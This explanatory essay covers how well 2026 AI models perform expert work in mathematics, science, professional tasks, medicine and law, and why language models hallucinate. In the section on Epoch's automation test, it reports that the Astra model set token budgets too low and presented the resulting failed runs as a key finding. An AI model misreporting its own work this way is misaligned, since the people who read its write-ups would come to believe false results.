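On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It set 10,000 agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools, to work for 88 hours, and they found a case in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Mathematicians accept the proof but have learned little from it. Landymore (2026) reported that Maynard said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof, and that Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans". In a dispute over credit, some mathematicians also accused OpenAI of essentially taking their work.

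In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) considers this a serious failing, because academic mathematics aims at understanding and answers are only part of it. Doctoral candidates have to meet this standard too, and would have to rewrite a correct thesis if the examiners couldn't follow it.

But people can sometimes do the rewriting. An AI proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis before the full one was settled, and human experts had unpacked that proof by October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The models can also help. Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper unaided, so she asked Astra for one of the paper's central claims, and it assembled the answer from passages throughout the text.

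### How Tao and the critics have responded

Tao, a Fields Medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has changed his assessment of the models a great deal. In September 2024, he compared working with OpenAI's o1 to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. Two years later, he and 24 other Fields Medallists declared that models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", in a statement published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026).

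In June 2026, a group of mathematicians warned against hype. The September declaration objected instead to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, which it said harmed mathematics. Tao asked what would have happened if AI had arrived twenty years earlier. According to 梦晨's summary, Zhang, who was working in a sandwich shop before his breakthrough, could not have competed. Tao worried that a problem that could have drawn people into the field and led to new questions might yield only a viral post. He suggested that companies race to announce new insights instead of solutions.

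At Davos in January 2026, LeCun objected that language models can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. Kahn reported that he pointed to the lack of domestic robots. Proofs wouldn't refute this objection, however many the models produced. LeCun's earlier claim that models can't invent solutions to new problems was disproved in 2026.

Mitchell's position is harder to test with theorems. In a keynote at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, she argued that researchers should study models as psychologists study babies and animals, with controls that rule out simpler explanations. A Lean certificate shows that a proof is correct, but not how the model found it. By 2025, Kambhampati had accepted that reasoning models plan much better than their predecessors. He attributed the improvement to training that rewards answers a checker accepts, and he still wanted an outside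 checker. The 2026 proofs fit his account fairly well, since Lean is such a checker.

People also posed the famous problems that the models solved. At Davos, Hassabis said that AI would have to come up with breakthrough conjectures of its own, which he called "much harder" than proving existing ones. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it for directions to explore, but they usually supplied the specific research question themselves. This is evidence of how scientists use ChatGPT, though, and a model might be better at choosing questions than that use suggests.

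### Sciences that need experiments

Biology and materials science have no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to run an experiment to find out whether an idea is right. AI may be making these experiments a bigger bottleneck. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science* reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI output.

Physics can partly avoid the problem, because researchers can check a theoretical result by calculation. *PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 recent papers from *Physical Review Letters* into research tasks. Each task gave the model a goal but no method, and the model could run code but not search the web. The best of six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.27 out of 100. For most of the models, about half of the errors came from choosing the wrong concept or formula, and arithmetic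 was a smaller problem. All six models date from early 2026 or before, so the result is weak evidence about Astra.

*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 330 multiple-choice problems about materials. The problems describe real studies and ask models to predict a withheld result or draw a conclusion from the evidence. Astra scored 53.7%, the highest of any general-purpose model. On questions with several correct options, 83% of the general-purpose models' wrong answers included an outcome that the study had not found. In one case, three leading models all explained why a stronger bond between fibre and plastic need not make a stronger material, but only one picked the result the experimenters had measured.

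The benchmark has no expert baseline, so it's unclear how far below a specialist this puts Astra. Specialists run experiments because they can't reliably predict the results either. Chen's team also raised a much smaller model's score from 36.7% to 55.4% by training it further, largely on materials papers, so some of the shortfall is probably due to missing specialist knowledge.

Attempts to automate the whole research process have had modest results. Google's AI co-scientist is a set of Gemini agents that propose and criticise hypotheses. In 2025, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. Within two days it suggested the answer that his group had reached after years of work but had not yet published. However, it had been given an earlier paper by the group that contained an important part of the answer. The AI Scientist, from the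 Tokyo company Sakana AI, generates machine-learning ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored high enough for acceptance. The company withdrew that paper as planned, and judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

In September 2026, Anthropic made a bigger claim, that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why*).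 He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

The Copenhagen team's work suggests that the finding is real. It is much less clear that the agents made it independently, and in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. A mathematician can check a proof in Lean without knowing where it came from. But the claim that the agents' finding was original depends on what they had seen and what people had told them, and outsiders can't easily check either.

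### Skill at the bench

Experimental research also takes practical skill that scientists pick up by working beside each other and rarely write down. In April 2025, researchers at SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, with colleagues, released the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about solving practical problems in laboratory work. Virologists answered questions from their own specialities, with internet access, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them.

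A model that answers questions correctly may still not help someone else do the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. The models made no significant difference to how many people completed a core set of tasks (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without).

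So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025 and people without laboratory training. A trained virologist might get much more out of the same advice, and a 2026 model might give better advice.

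## Can the models be relied on for an expert's work?

Epoch AI, the group behind FrontierMath, has tested this by giving models its own staff's work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an early attempt, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave his regular tasks to the best agents then available, and the agents failed every task.

The group ran a larger test in October 2026. It gave six leading models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help. This is a little harsh, since a new employee could ask a colleague, but a client who wants to hand over a job completely would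 expect the same.

Epoch graded the results with a rubric, a list of the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why that result doesn't put the models two-thirds of the way to automation. If a human had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. When a report meets 13 of its 20 requirements, someone still has to find out which seven it misses and fix them. Those seven may also be the hard ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that anyone could run.

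One of the failures came in a pilot experiment that Astra had to run on other models. It set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This would worry a research supervisor more than a low score, because someone who read only the write-up would have believed a false result and would have had to look at the runs themselves to find the error.

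The models did better when Epoch specified the task closely, as in coding and data analysis. When Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its style, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. But Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try. Epoch removed basic charts from the test and now partly automates them, so the 65% average leaves out some work that the models can already do.

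*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models on eleven tasks in November, and none met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The results show that a high benchmark score guarantees little, but eleven tasks from one small organisation, graded against its own standards, can't represent expert work in general.

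### 85% on one test, 6% on another

The models do much better on OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations and include drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Each task comes with the files needed to do it. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

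Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when GDPval was released, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI's launch table for Astra has no GDPval score.

A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are. When OpenAI had graders re-examine the comparisons GPT-5 lost, the graders called about 3% of its answers catastrophic, meaning they could do real harm, for instance through a wrong diagnosis. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also object that GDPval chose its occupations by their share of the economy, although AI's effects are very uneven. They have built a competing benchmark around the fields where they expect frontier models to matter most.

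The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests models on 240 whole projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of more than 25 hours and $580 per project. Human judges compare each model's result with the one a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it as at least as good.

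The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of this sixfold rise may come from a better test setup. Each agent now has up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticises its work until the result is satisfactory or the budget runs out. The critic helps because agents tend to overrate their own work.

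GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. Project length doesn't easily explain it either, because models did no worse on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects that had taken people longer. The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides. Many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, animation, architecture or sound, and the agent has to operate specialist software and notice when the result looks or sounds wrong.

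One architecture project called for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A client would have had to open the 3D file to find this out.

An automated judge is likely to miss such things too. The Center for AI Safety built one, calibrated it on older models, and found that it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the newest ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use one model to check another's work.

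### Does AI save experts time?

A model that can't replace an expert can still be a useful assistant. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in a randomised trial published in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced software developers, who supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

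The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code extremely well, so a model could tell them little. The finding that they misjudged the time saved may hold up longer than the slowdown itself. Much of the praise for AI at work also relies on people's own estimates of the time it saves.

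METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggests a speed-up instead, but it is hard to interpret. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so METR thought the true speed-up was likely larger and decided to redesign the experiment.

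Unlike GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, these trials count the time a developer loses reading a model's code and then rejecting it. GDPval leaves that time out because nobody has to use the model's answer.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) had already shown how much the benefit of AI varies from task to task. The study, led from Harvard Business School, tested how access to GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. For another task, the researchers hid the decisive clue in interview notes that contradicted a first reading of the spreadsheet. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI. Karpathy later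 called this kind of unevenness jagged intelligence. The consultants had little warning of when to distrust the model because the tasks looked similar in difficulty.

### Diagnosis

Medicine has produced some of the strongest results for AI. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that has language models act as a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses and challenge each other. MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the physicians correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

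The physicians had reference materials, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in Microsoft's 2025 preprint. In the preprint, doctors worked without books, colleagues or a search engine and got only 20% right. The gap in the new study is still very large, and the emergency cases make it harder to argue that the system is good only at rare cases. However, the study compared MAI-DxO with generalists, and a hospital would normally send the hardest cases to a specialist.

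Simulated cases also leave out much of a doctor's job. In the 2025 version, another language model answered questions from the case file clearly and truthfully, whereas real patients forget symptoms, play them down or describe them badly. If someone ordered a test that the real patient had never had, the model made up a plausible result. A doctor can see that someone is short of breath or examine a painful abdomen, and may have to decide that a patient needs no tests. Every published case has a known diagnosis, but many real patients go home without one. Simulations also leave out what happens after treatment, such as harm from a wrong treatment or a return visit when treatment fails.

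After reviewing hundreds of studies, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla concluded in a separate paper in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, that AI alone is likely to be better at the cognitive parts of medicine than either a physician or a physician working with AI. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, replied that some of the studies were simulations, not blinded experiments (Landymore, 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*). He added that others contradicted the paper's conclusion, including a February article that found most patients had trouble getting expert help from a chatbot.

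He probably meant a trial with 1,298 people that Oxford researchers published in *Nature Medicine* that month. The models alone identified a relevant condition from written descriptions of patients 94.9% of the time. Members of the public who used the same models on the same descriptions did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without the models. The users often left out important details. The models were old, including GPT-4o, and a newer model might ask better questions. But the trial shows that a model can score much higher alone than people do when using it, which supports Whyte's objection to relying on simulations.

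Both sides have something at stake, since Khosla's firm was an early investor in OpenAI and the association represents doctors. Whyte wants the tools used within a care plan that a physician governs. Blinded trials with real patients, unlike simulated cases, could settle whether the physician still improves the result.

### From the bar exam to the courtroom

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), found that this percentile came from comparing GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it once. Against first-time takers, he put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays, which are the part of the exam most like a lawyer's work. Against those who passed, and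 so could become lawyers, he put it at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

By then, lawyers had begun to rely on chatbots. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. He had counted more than 1,200 by April 2026, about 800 of them from the United States.

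The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI and turn out fine. It includes people who represented themselves, and it misses any invented case that no judge or opponent noticed. It also reflects carelessness by the filers, since looking up a citation takes a few minutes. But a junior lawyer who made up precedents would lose their job, however good their exam results, and a supervisor who has to look up every case is redoing part of the work.

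### Why models make things up

An invented court case is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training.

A model first learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If a birthday appears only once in the training data, the model has little evidence to learn it from. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of such facts appear exactly once, a model at this stage should be expected to get at least about a fifth of them wrong, even with error-free training data.

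Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. But developers want high scores on benchmarks, and most benchmarks, including GPQA, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, it earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing gives a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever there is any chance of being right.

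Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so "I don't know" is the better response. At 75%, the two choices have the same expected score.

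The scoring rule can change which of two OpenAI models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. But if each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost three, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −56. Both scores are worse than the zero a model would get by declining every question.

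The proposal works only if a model can judge how likely it is to be right. It also suits questions with a single correct answer better than open-ended work. In Epoch's pilot experiment, Astra misread its own data, and there was no obvious point at which it should have said "I don't know".

Hallucination rates have fallen, though different tests give very different figures. On OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. OpenAI gave no scores for competing models. The benchmark probably measures something narrower than the share of a model's statements that are false. OpenAI lists it among its alignment tests, and the improvement matches the company's remark that Astra is three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities. A model that describes its capabilities accurately could still make up facts, such as a court case.

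Astra's 51% on AA-Omniscience, the independent test by Artificial Analysis, is closer to what a lawyer or doctor would want to know. Of the questions Astra didn't get right, it answered 51% wrongly and declined the rest. If a model with the same rate got 60 out of 100 questions right, it would give about 20 wrong answers and decline about 20. With a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, it would score close to zero, about what it would get by declining every question.
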